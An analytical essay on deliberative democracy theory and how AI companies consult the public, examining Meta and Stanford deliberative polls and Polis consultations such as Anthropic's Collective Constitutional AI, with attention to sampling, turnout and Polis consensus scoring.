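In her 2019 book, Lafont gives an important role to the right to challenge laws in court. Fishkin replies that her objection to minipublics also applies to lawsuits. Hardly anyone brings one, perhaps no larger a share of the public than sits on a minipublic, and everyone else has to live with the ruling. Although all citizens have the right to sue, they also have an equal chance of being selected for a random sample. He adds that courts can let people down. The US Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage but also struck down key parts of the Voting Rights Act.

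Lafont replies that the number of people who sue is the wrong measure, because a case can reopen a public debate that many others join. Newspapers improve public discussion even though their readers do not write them. A court also has to give reasons, so the losing side learns what it must argue against next time, which a secret ballot would not reveal. She denies that lawsuits are the main form of self-government and says they matter only alongside elections, political movements and a public willing to listen.

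This explains how an institution with few participants can help a whole society deliberate. It does not meet Fishkin's demand for a plan that gets most people to take part, and her defence would apply equally to a well-publicised minipublic. Lafont would not mind the second point, since she wants minipublics to feed public debate in this way and objects to letting them settle that debate.

### One forum or a whole society?

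Simone Chambers made a broader complaint in a 2009 article subtitled "Has Deliberative Democracy Abandoned Mass Democracy?" She argued that theorists had become so pessimistic about the mass public that they had turned to designing small forums, neglecting an older question about how public discussion as a whole should influence the state.

Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas disagreed about that question well before minipublics became common. In 1989 Cohen described an ideal deliberation in which free and equal people give each other reasons, and he proposed that democratic institutions mirror it. Habermas objected in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a complex society cannot run itself as one large deliberation. In his account, people discuss problems informally in the media, in associations and in everyday life, while parliaments and courts deliberate under formal rules and make the decisions.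 Cohen later argued that this left citizens too far from power. With Charles Sabel, he proposed that citizens solve public problems directly in local bodies that learn from one another.

In *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), Habermas writes that public debate should produce well-informed disagreement, which then shapes how people vote and who sits in parliament. Minipublics can guide and educate others, but because they are samples, they cannot replace the electorate's decisions. He therefore agrees with Lafont that minipublics should not have binding power. But he expects less of ordinary citizens than Cohen or Fishkin does, since he asks them only to follow a debate and vote.

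Mansbridge and colleagues (2012) developed this division of labour further in *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy*, proposing to judge a whole political system by how well it informs decisions, encourages mutual respect and includes people as equals. One institution can then make up for what another lacks. In Fishkin's terms, a minipublic could supply deliberation while a referendum supplies political equality and mass participation. Ireland did roughly this when a citizens' assembly of 99 members considered abortion before the 2018 referendum.

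Critics doubt that separate institutions can jointly achieve the values in this way. David Owen and Graham Smith objected in 2015 that a system could count as deliberative on this approach even if citizens hardly deliberated with each other. Lafont finds the approach useful for seeing how institutions fit together, but insists that citizens living under the system must be able to endorse it, whatever an outside observer thinks. The approach can fail in practice, too. If voters in a referendum know nothing about the minipublic's reasons, their uninformed opinions decide the result and the benefit of its deliberation is lost. Dividing the values among institutions works only if campaigns, journalists or the voters themselves pass the reasons from one institution to the next.

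### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of this dispute is factual. Researchers could have two samples deliberate on the same issue and compare the results to test whether a sample's conclusions predict what other people would think. They could also measure how much outsiders learn from published reasons, or check whether court cases widen public debate.

Surveys can measure whether outsiders accept a minipublic's conclusions. In a study that Lafont discusses, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were more willing to accept the outcome of a citizens' assembly when they saw its members as being like them. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people liked the outcome. Respondents also wanted the assembly to include enough people who shared whatever trait mattered most for the issue, as well as people from the opposing side. Lafont replies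 that public attitudes cannot show whether a minipublic deserves acceptance, since that depends on the quality of the arguments for it.

Better evidence would not settle her main disagreement with Fishkin. She grants, for the sake of argument, that a sample can match the public perfectly before it deliberates, and she accepts that its conclusions can show what most people would think if they were informed. But she denies that people can be bound by something they would agree to but have not agreed to. Fishkin thinks that a government has to follow something, and that a considered majority is a better guide for a collective decision than an unconsidered one. But he also calls mass participation a stand-in for universal consent, so he accepts that a sample's decision lacks something even when it correctly predicts what the public would think.

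### Does advice need the same justification?

Most minipublics only advise, and policymakers can pick the recommendations they like, as Vrydagh (2020) points out in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a roundup of the debate. Advice seems to need less justification than a binding decision, because nobody has to obey it.

Lafont favours several uses of this kind. A minority whose view wins over a minipublic can use the result to challenge the majority. If the public and a minipublic both want a law that politicians refuse to pass, the politicians can no longer claim that voters haven't thought about it. Her example is background checks for gun sales in the United States, which 85 percent of the public supported. Minipublics could also warn people about matters they have barely heard of, such as gene editing or trade agreements negotiated in secret.

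The line between advice and power is hard to draw. Fishkin asks whether Mongolia's deliberative poll breaks Lafont's rule, since parliament adopted some of its recommendations. Lafont replies that she opposes only power that bypasses citizens and connects a minipublic directly to the political system. She approves of Ronald van Crombrugge's proposal for assemblies whose topics citizens choose, even though only the ideas that survive the assembly would reach parliament, which in effect gives the assembly a veto. She judges such arrangements by whether they give other citizens more influence over the result.

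By that standard, even advice to voters can be a problem. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that people who have no time to study a referendum could follow a minipublic's recommendation. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65 percent of the vote, but wins 80 percent because passive voters do this. The extra voters chose to defer, but they did so blindly in Lafont's sense, and the result exaggerates public support and damages the campaign against the proposal.

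A small sample's advice seems to need more justification the harder it is for everyone else to reject it. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that Japan's government commissioned a deliberative poll on energy with 285 participants in 2012, and that Fishkin described it as the first that any government had commissioned before a national decision. The government still had to make the decision, and voters could remove it if they disliked the result. An AI company that consults a sample also keeps the final decision, but its users cannot vote its executives out, so calling the consultation advisory protects them less than it protects citizens. If the company promises in advance to follow the sample, people who disagree with the result can complain or stop using the product, but they cannot vote to reverse it.

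## What do small deliberative samples on AI achieve, and what do they give up?

Technology companies now consult the kind of small sample that Fishkin and Lafont argue about. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. The forum was a deliberative poll, so in theory it secured political equality and deliberation and gave up mass participation. Records of this forum and several similar ones can help show how far that holds in practice.

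### One forum from start to finish

Polling firms first recruit a sample in each country. Meta, which has held such forums with the lab since 2022, says participants get help with technology, internet access and childcare if they need it. Participants answer a first survey, rating most proposals from 0 to 10, and receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each one.

For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profit organisations checked these materials for balance and accuracy, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose separate Global Dialogues on AI also informed the forum's plans. Some reviewers later answered participants' questions as experts.

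The discussions take place by video in groups of eight to ten. An automated moderator runs them and prompts people who have said little. As is usual in a deliberative poll, the groups put questions to experts, participants take a second survey, and most of these forums have a control group.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the user had to give final approval. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to the local culture, and they wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

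Neither Meta's summary nor the lab's announcement gives the hours of discussion, any control-group results or a percentage for any of these opinions. The lab offers a full briefing on request. Fishkin answered Lafont that outsiders can examine the reasons that changed participants' minds, but readers of these two accounts cannot tell how many minds changed. The lab has published more detail about some of its other forums on technology.

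| Date | Topic | Participants | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 6,488 | 32 countries |
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| October 2025 | US policy on AI | 254 | United States |
| November 2025 | AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum) | 503 | India, United States |
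| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | 580 | India, United States |

Organisers' participant counts differ slightly. Meta gives 6,488 for the 2022 forum, while the lab says "more than 6,300". Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives a rounded figure of 550, but the lab's reports list 319 Americans and 261 Indians, a total of 580.

Participants in the US policy forum discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. For 52 people, the margin of error is about 14 points even if the sample is random. A 60 percent majority in the Colorado group could therefore be a minority view in the state.

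### Who comes?

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of recruitment, for the 2023 forum on chatbots. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, and a third of them (5,476) were interested in taking part in online discussions. YouGov put 1,502 of these people in the control group and invited the other 3,974 to a weekend event. Of those invited, 1,545 (39 percent) took part. Turnout was lowest in Brazil, at 32 percent, and highest in Spain, at 44 percent.

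Chang and colleagues report an overall participation rate of 9.4 percent, the share of people interviewed who took part. But the control group never received an invitation. If YouGov had invited everyone who was interested and they had turned up at the same rate, the figure would have been about 13 percent. The comparable figure in Neblo and colleagues' experiment was 22 percent, for an hour online with a member of Congress. The lower rate is not surprising, because a weekend takes far more time. Still, about seven in eight people would have stayed away, and the result could be misleading if their views differ from those of the people who came.

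Adults also did not have an equal chance of being invited, because YouGov's panels consist of people who chose to join them, and anyone outside the panels had no chance. Participants in the chatbot forum selected themselves three times, by joining the panel, expressing interest and turning up. Unlike a random sample, a panel is therefore open to organised groups, although a campaign would find it hard to get many supporters through all three stages.

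YouGov tries to correct imbalances by weighting the answers. If women are half the population but 40 percent of the participants, each woman's answers count 1.25 times and each man's count 0.83 times. This makes each group's influence proportional to its share of the population, but gives individual participants unequal weight. YouGov weighted the chatbot samples by age, gender and education, and the American sample by race as well. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the general population of each country. That follows only if the people who took part have the same opinions as people of the same age, gender and education who did not.

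People interested in AI may have been more likely to attend, and weighting by age or education would not fully correct for that. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Those who had never used one were generally more cautious about the proposals, so a sample with too few of them would make the public look more permissive than it is. The two groups' opinions generally moved closer together over the weekend, which would reduce this error in the final results.

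The Indian sample in the wearables forum has more obvious problems. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes it as representative of the general population, but 62 percent of participants were men, 62 percent were under 35 and only 18 percent lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. About 45 percent were university graduates. The discussions were in Hindi, so people who don't speak it could not have taken part. The American sample was more balanced, with almost equal numbers of men and women and 24 percent from rural areas.

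The lab found that the Indian participants closely matched their control group in age, gender and urban residence, though they were somewhat more educated. But both groups had an excess of young city dwellers, so the match does not make the sample representative. In the chatbot forum, too, YouGov drew the control group from people who wanted to take part. Comparing participants with controls can help measure the effect of deliberation, but it provides little information about the two-thirds of respondents who were not interested.

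People also drop out between the surveys. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that in India's part of the 2024 forum, 1,068 people answered the first survey and 570 entered the participant and control groups, but only 271 completed the final survey. A sample that looks balanced when organisers draw it can therefore be less balanced by the final survey.

### Who speaks?

Political equality also depends on whether every participant gets to speak in the group discussions and so can influence the others. After the 2022 forum, 78 percent of participants said that members of their group took part relatively equally, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. In the wearables forum, more than 90 percent in each country agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to participate.

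The wearables reports give participants' impressions but not how long each person spoke, so readers cannot tell whether graduates spoke more than people who left school early, or men more than women. It is also easier to give people a chance to speak than to give them equal influence. If one member of a group of ten sounds like an expert, the others may defer to that person even when the software gives everyone the same number of minutes.

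The moderator could also be a source of unequal influence. In the wearables forum, 20 percent of participants in the United States and 51 percent in India agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". The survey did not establish why they thought so. The platform prompts groups to consider arguments on both sides, and some participants may have taken these prompts as pressure to change their minds. But if half the participants in a consultation suspect the moderator of steering them, its organisers should find out why before they treat the result as the participants' own judgment.

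### What do participants learn?

The wearables forum tested participants on five multiple-choice questions before and after the event. The percentages of correct answers come from the lab's Indian report and a separate American one by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab:

| Question | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is frontier AI (the most advanced kind)? | 51% | 79% | 57% | 75% |
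| What are AI wearables? | 46% | 60% | 35% | 33% |
| What are hallucinations (false AI outputs)? | 38% | 55% | 39% | 48% |
| What kind of data do language models use? | 12% | 13% | 17% | 16% |
| How do AI models learn? | 40% | 47% | 38% | 42% |

Before deliberating, participants in both samples answered an average of about 37 percent of the questions correctly. Afterward, the Americans averaged 51 percent and the Indians 43 percent. Even after deliberating about AI wearables, two-thirds of the Indian participants did not choose the best description of them. Perhaps the question or its translation was confusing, since most people would probably have some idea of what smart glasses are after discussing them for hours.

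The lab's other forums had similarly mixed results. In 2022 the average gain on nine questions was about ten points. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants had better factual knowledge after the 2024 forum but still struggled with technical points such as hallucinations.

How much participants' lack of technical knowledge matters depends on the question. People can judge whether a stranger's glasses should record them in a café without knowing how engineers train a language model. But the wearables forum also asked participants about sharing personal data in exchange for better products, and about six in seven did not know what kind of data language models use. That is a real weakness on this subject. The participants exchanged reasons, but they lacked some of the good information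 that Fishkin's definition of deliberation also requires.

### Which opinions change?

The Indian participants changed their minds most clearly about always-on glasses, which continuously process the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record. Support fell from 52.5 percent before deliberation to 39.4 percent afterwards, while opposition rose from 30 to 52 percent. (The text of the lab's report gives final support as 29.4 percent, but only 39.4 fits with its other percentages.) The Japanese pension poll also lost its initial majority. The Indian participants worried about recording people without their consent and about leaks of sensitive information.

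Participants in the chatbot forum became less supportive of letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user. Among Americans, support fell from 44 to 34 percent and opposition rose from 36 to 52 percent. Opposition also rose by 11 to 14 points in Brazil, Germany and Spain. Because each country deliberated separately, a similar shift in all four is better evidence than a large change in one. In each country, 78 to 88 percent supported the practice if users would know about it and could delete their history.

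Some changes in opinion are smaller than they look. In the American wearables sample, support for governments deciding how people can use AI glasses in public rose from 32 to 39 percent, but the average score on the ten-point scale rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of people with no opinion fell from 11 to 3 percent, about as much as support rose. The discussion seems to have helped undecided people take a position, but there is little sign that it won over opponents of government rules.

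These figures can't prove that deliberation caused the change unless they are compared with a control group. For the chatbot forum, Chang and colleagues compare how opinions changed among participants and controls. The wearables reports compare the groups only before the event, although the controls took both surveys. Retaking a questionnaire is unlikely to explain a 22-point rise in opposition to always-on glasses, but the cause of a five- or six-point change is much less certain.

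Dropout makes even a comparison with a control group harder to interpret. In the chatbot forum, 74 percent of the control group completed the second survey, but only 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate did. Those who spent a weekend deliberating may have been more curious or more open to persuasion than the controls, who only had to answer another survey. If so, part of the difference between the groups would reflect who stayed rather than the effect of deliberation.

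An earlier deliberative poll on AI in government did use control groups to test for an effect. Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues asked participants about using AI in decisions on parole, where to settle refugees and a welfare-to-work programme. According to CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, the main finding was that participants became more supportive overall as they learned more about these uses.

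Participants in the forums with Meta also became more positive about AI. The lab asked about AI's effect on people's lives in 11 national samples between 2023 and 2025, and the share who considered it positive rose in every sample, by 1 to 12 percentage points. In the American wearables sample, it rose from 38 to 47 percent. Better information may have calmed exaggerated fears. Participants may also have become more comfortable with the technology after a weekend on an AI-assisted platform, and the materials may have made its benefits more vivid than its drawbacks. Meta has an obvious interest in the result, so independent reviewers would need to check the materials for that imbalance in particular.

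Specific opinions did not always move in AI's favour, as the example of the always-on glasses shows. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI rose by 6 to 11 points in three of the four countries and stayed level in Brazil, but it fell in the 2024 forum, where the countries and the technology under discussion were different. Deliberation does not seem to lead every sample to the same conclusion, which makes crude manipulation less likely but also makes it harder to predict what people elsewhere would decide.

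### Who chooses the questions?

Everyone in a deliberative poll has an equal vote on the proposals, but the organisers write them. Meta describes the choice of topic as the first step in its process, and it chose the four countries for the chatbot forum. Participants in the wearables forum could say whether individuals, companies, governments or the AI assistant should decide how people use the glasses in public, or whether there should be no rules. None of the published proposals covered whether stores should sell the glasses or people should be able to wear them in public.

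The groups write their own questions for the experts, so they can raise an objection that the briefing materials missed. But the objection appears in the final percentages only if the questionnaire already includes a proposal that reflects it, however many participants find it convincing. An advisory committee can reduce this problem by insisting on a wider range of options. Participants who are politically equal to one another still do not have an equal say with the company over what they vote on.

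### What can two countries show about a worldwide product?

After deliberation, 74 percent of Indian participants in the wearables forum supported governments deciding how people use AI glasses in public, compared with 39 percent of Americans. If both countries count equally, average support is 56.5 percent. If India counts four times as much, roughly in proportion to its population, the average is 67 percent. Meta might weight the countries by how many people own its glasses, which could bring the average below 50 percent. Deliberation within each country does not settle which of these averages represents the public.

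The contrast may also partly reflect different habits in answering surveys, since some people may tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to support each of the five proposals about who should decide in public, including the one for having no rules. On average, they supported nearly three of the five, while Americans supported fewer than two. Within India, support for government decisions (74 percent) was only slightly higher than support for letting people decide for themselves (71 percent), so "India prefers government control" would be a poor summary.

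Results from two countries can also mislead about a third. In the chatbot forum, participants rated a proposal to let chatbots personalise answers using people's online activity. After deliberating, 65 percent of Brazilians and 59 percent of Spaniards were in favour, but only 43 percent of Americans and 32 percent of Germans. A company that had consulted only Americans and Germans would have found no majority for the proposal. When the proposal required users' permission, majorities in all four countries supported it, from 58 percent in Germany to 83 percent in Brazil.

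Agreement across such different countries is probably the most useful result for a global product. In the wearables forum, 86 percent of American participants and 81 percent of Indian participants wanted to control when the glasses process their surroundings and what the glasses record. Developers have good reason to expect many people elsewhere to want this too, but much less reason to expect agreement about the role of government.

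The 2022 forum on virtual reality came much closer to a worldwide sample, covering 32 countries and 23 languages, but it represented only social media users, and China was largely missing. Participants strongly supported several measures against bullying. For example, support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. They were less willing to punish people, and support for removing spaces with repeated bullying reached only 43 percent.

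A worldwide sample does not guarantee that people from different countries deliberate together. In the 2023, 2024 and wearables forums, participants exchanged reasons with opponents only within their own country. Americans who distrusted government rules therefore never had to answer Indians who wanted them, although this was one of the largest disagreements the wearables forum found. A single rule for a global product would have to apply in both countries.

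### The people outside the forums

The six forums in the table had about 10,260 participants in total. For a product with a billion users, that would be about one user in 100,000. The Industry-Wide Forum's participants alone would be one in two million. A company would need about 77,000 forums as large as the one in 2022 to involve just over half of the users.

People outside the sample also miss the benefits that participants gain, and publishing a report does not pass these on. After the 2022 forum, the share of participants who thought they had opinions worth listening to on the issues rose from 72 to 79 percent, and 75 percent said they had learned a lot about people very different from them. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent after the 2024 forum. Verba attributes benefits of this kind to participation.

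Other users can still benefit if a company acts on what participants concluded. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions". In a more recent overview, Meta says that they inform its products and policies, and gives the example of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says the 2022 forum played a direct role in the tool's addition. It also briefs the teams that make its glasses on the results of the wearables forum. Meta has promised to publish updates on what it does with participants' conclusions, but it alone decides whether to follow them.

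## What do Polis-style consultations on AI achieve, and what do they give up?

Taking part in a Polis consultation is far less demanding than taking part in a deliberative poll. Participants vote whenever they like, and organisers don't need to arrange meetings or discussion groups, so an AI company could in principle use Polis to consult millions of people. But the best-known Polis consultation on AI had only about 1,000 participants.

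### How Polis sorts people into groups

The organiser writes a prompt and usually adds some "seed" statements to start people off. Participants see one statement at a time, from the organiser or another participant, and can agree, disagree or pass.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how their software processes votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because most people see only some of the statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and it leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

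With 200 statements, each person's votes form a row of 200 numbers, too many to plot. Polis reduces them to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. If people who want strict rules for AI in medicine also tend to want them in finance, the first direction might run from strict to permissive. Polis then plots each participant as a point on a map, close to others who voted similarly.

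K-means clustering then divides the points into groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. Polis runs this with two to five groups and selects the number that separates the points most clearly. The software does not use the wording of the statements, so organisers have to work out what each group's members have in common from the statements they agreed with.

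Polis always sorts participants into at least two groups, even when they agree about nearly everything. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis consultations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. In 42 of those, his number differed from the one Polis had reported. Polis updates its groups as votes come in and starts each calculation from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. But the grouping can affect which statements win, because Polis uses it to measure consensus.

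### Why a more popular statement can lose

The measure is called group-aware consensus. Polis first estimates the agreement rate in each group as (1 + agreements) ÷ (2 + votes). The extra 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. If only two members have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 75 percent instead of 100. A pass counts as a vote, so someone who is unsure lowers the rate as much as an opponent does. Polis then multiplies the groups' rates together.

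Suppose 800 of 1,000 participants are in group A and 200 are in group B. This example ignores the small adjustment for low vote counts.

| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Support overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| Statement Y | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 |

Anthropic's 2023 consultation had a threshold of 0.723. Statement X would pass and Statement Y would fail, although 14 more people support Y.

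Multiplying the rates departs from political equality because it gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so each member of the small group has more influence. Statement X's score falls by 0.0045 if one member of group B turns against it, but by only about 0.0011 if one member of group A does. A member of group B therefore has about four times as much influence as a member of group A on Statement X, and about six and a half times as much on Statement Y.

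Small and colleagues chose this measure to protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. It could help people whose values put them on the losing side of most votes, for whom Lafont's objection to minipublics is strongest. But it protects them only if Polis groups them together. Suppose 56 of the 1,000 participants reject a statement that everyone else supports. If all 56 are in group B, its agreement rate is 72 percent and the statement just fails. If they are spread across both groups in proportion to the groups' sizes, the score is 0.89 and the statement passes easily.

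A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90 percent of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. If Polis found four groups instead of three, the statement would fall below the 0.723 threshold even if nobody changed their vote. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) instead measures consensus by the lowest agreement rate in any group, which would stay at 90 percent however many groups there were. But a small group could still lower the score of a statement that most people support.

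### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging which of two responses is better. As of 2023, its own employees had written the list. For an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to propose and vote on principles through Polis. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

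Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this screen, they had received confused and off-topic statements, even after trying to teach participants about the subject.

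The screen weakened the case that the sample represented the public. In a March 2023 survey, 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues cite this as a sign that the screen would not bias the sample too much, but it means that about 42 percent had not heard of ChatGPT, and some who had would also have failed the screen. Meta's 2023 forum gave everyone briefing materials and a weekend of discussion, so it could include people who had never used a chatbot, who tended to be more cautious. Anthropic's consultation offered much less help, so its lack of deliberation also made it less politically equal.

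Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed about three-quarters of them, leaving 275. Organisers of the consultations that Gelauff studied rejected fewer than half. Many of the statements the moderators removed were duplicates or nonsense, so their loss did little harm. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of doing so, though people might still have wanted to debate whether an AI system should.

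Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the team wanted the public's version to be about as long so that the training method would work. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements that passed moderation were left out. The team then combined similar statements into 75 principles.

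### How many people took part?

Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants in the experiment, while the news site DailyAI reported 1,094. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) mentions that the team removed invalid participants from the raw data, so 1,094 is probably the number before removal and 1,002 the number after. Polis can also produce two totals, because its data files separately count everyone who voted and everyone who voted enough to appear on the map, according to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software.

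Anthropic and Huang and colleagues both report 38,252 votes, or "an average of 34 votes per person". But 38,252 votes come to 38.2 each for 1,002 people and 35.0 each for 1,094. The published average may be votes per statement, since dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements gives 33.9. The 1,002 valid participants probably cast about 35 to 38 votes each, depending on whether the vote total includes the people the team removed.

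Even a participant who cast 38 votes would have voted on only 14 percent of the final 275 statements. Such gaps are common, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), because most people vote on a small set of statements. In Anthropic's consultation, each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes on average. A group containing a fifth of the voters would have cast about 28 of those. An 85 percent agreement rate based on 28 votes has a margin of error of about 13 points. Statement X in the example would fail if the smaller group's rate were 80 percent instead of 85, a difference of one or two voters. A score given to three decimal places is therefore much less precise than it looks.

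### What did the public's constitution contain?

About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Compared with the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and performed about as well in mathematics and language. Anthropic described the difference in bias as clear but small. It later added a disability rights principle from this work to Claude 3's constitution.

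Other principles gave developers little guidance. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Almost nobody would disagree with these, which helps them score well on a measure of consensus.

Harder questions did not make it through the consultation. The organisers included one seed statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. The consultation revealed this conflict but did not help people resolve it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

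### A quick format does not make a crowd

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots brought together 1,545 participants in four countries to deliberate for a weekend. That was about 50% more people than took part in Anthropic's consultation, where they voted for a few minutes on Polis. Anthropic's participants were easy to think of as a crowd because they voted online, even though there were fewer of them.

A consultation's format and its scale are separate choices. Brief voting without replies makes it practical to consult a huge crowd, but an organiser can also use it with a small recruited sample, as Anthropic did. Like a deliberative poll, Anthropic's consultation relied on a sample for political equality and gave up mass participation, but it also gave up most of the deliberation. In return, the organisers got results quickly and let participants write the proposals.

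Most Polis consultations are small, too. In Gelauff's collection, the median consultation had 332 participants. The largest had 33,547, but they were supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that used Polis in 2018 to ask what it should stand for, without seeking a cross-section of Germans.

| Consultation | Who could take part | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Invited members of survey panels in four countries | 1,545 | A weekend of discussion |
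| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Recruited US adults familiar with generative AI | 1,002 | Voting on statements |
| Uber in Taiwan, 2015 | Invited groups and people reached through social media | Nearly 2,000 | Voting on statements, then meetings |
| Aufstehen, 2018 | Supporters of the movement | 33,547 | Voting on statements |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025 | Anyone with a connection to the county | 7,890 | Voting on statements |

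### The open crowd in Bowling Green

The clearest contrast with Anthropic's recruited sample is a consultation on local planning in Bowling Green, the main city in Warren County, Kentucky. The county expects its population to grow quickly, and in February and March 2025 organisers asked people what the area should be like in 2050. The project's report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Participants cast 131 votes each on average, several times as many as Anthropic's did.

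Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* says that about one in ten Bowling Green residents took part. That figure is based on the city's population, but anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could take part. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, which repeats the claim, gives the county's population as 143,000. Measured against that population, turnout was at most 5.5 percent.

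A turnout of 5.5 percent is impressive for a planning consultation but falls far short of mass participation, even though the same share of a chatbot's billion users would be 55 million people.

Nobody can check whether these 7,890 people resembled the county, because the organisers stored no demographic data. This protected people's privacy and made it easier to join, but young people, homeowners or opponents of development could have been heavily over-represented. The number of people is also uncertain. Gelauff explains that Polis normally recognises a participant by a browser cookie, so a person who clears their cookies or uses a second device may be counted twice.

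People also had unequal influence because they could vote on as many of the 3,940 ideas as they liked. The average participant voted on about 3 percent of them. Someone who voted on hundreds had a say in far more of the results than someone who stopped after ten.

Sam Ford, whose firm helped run the consultation, told StateScoop that a high proportion of the statements had at least 80 percent agreement. He took this as evidence that local people agree more than they disagree. He may be right, but statements tend to draw more agreement than disagreement almost everywhere Polis is used. In Gelauff's collection, 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes did so.

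Part of the reason may be the order in which people see statements. Polis normally shows a statement more often if people agree with it. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects, if both divide the groups equally well. Gelauff found that a software bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so the weighting would have affected only part of the Bowling Green consultation. People may also prefer to write statements that others will like.

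Volunteers used the participants' ideas to write recommendations for county leaders, which appear in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The plan notes that people have called the consultation the largest town hall in American history. That comparison overstates how much the participants interacted, since people at a town hall can hear and answer each other.

A national project, "We the People", then used the same platform with a recruited sample. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes how about 2,500 Americans from every congressional district discussed the country's future. The pollster Scott Rasmussen said that the organisers matched the sample to the population by age, race, party, education and other characteristics. The project therefore has a better claim to political equality than the Bowling Green consultation. But its participants were only about one in 100,000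 American adults, so it gave up mass participation, the local consultation's main advantage.

### Taiwan added a second stage

In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process created by civic technologists that combines online voting with face-to-face meetings. Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to attract people of different genders and places. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After the statements were moderated and people who had cast fewer than seven votes were excluded, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.

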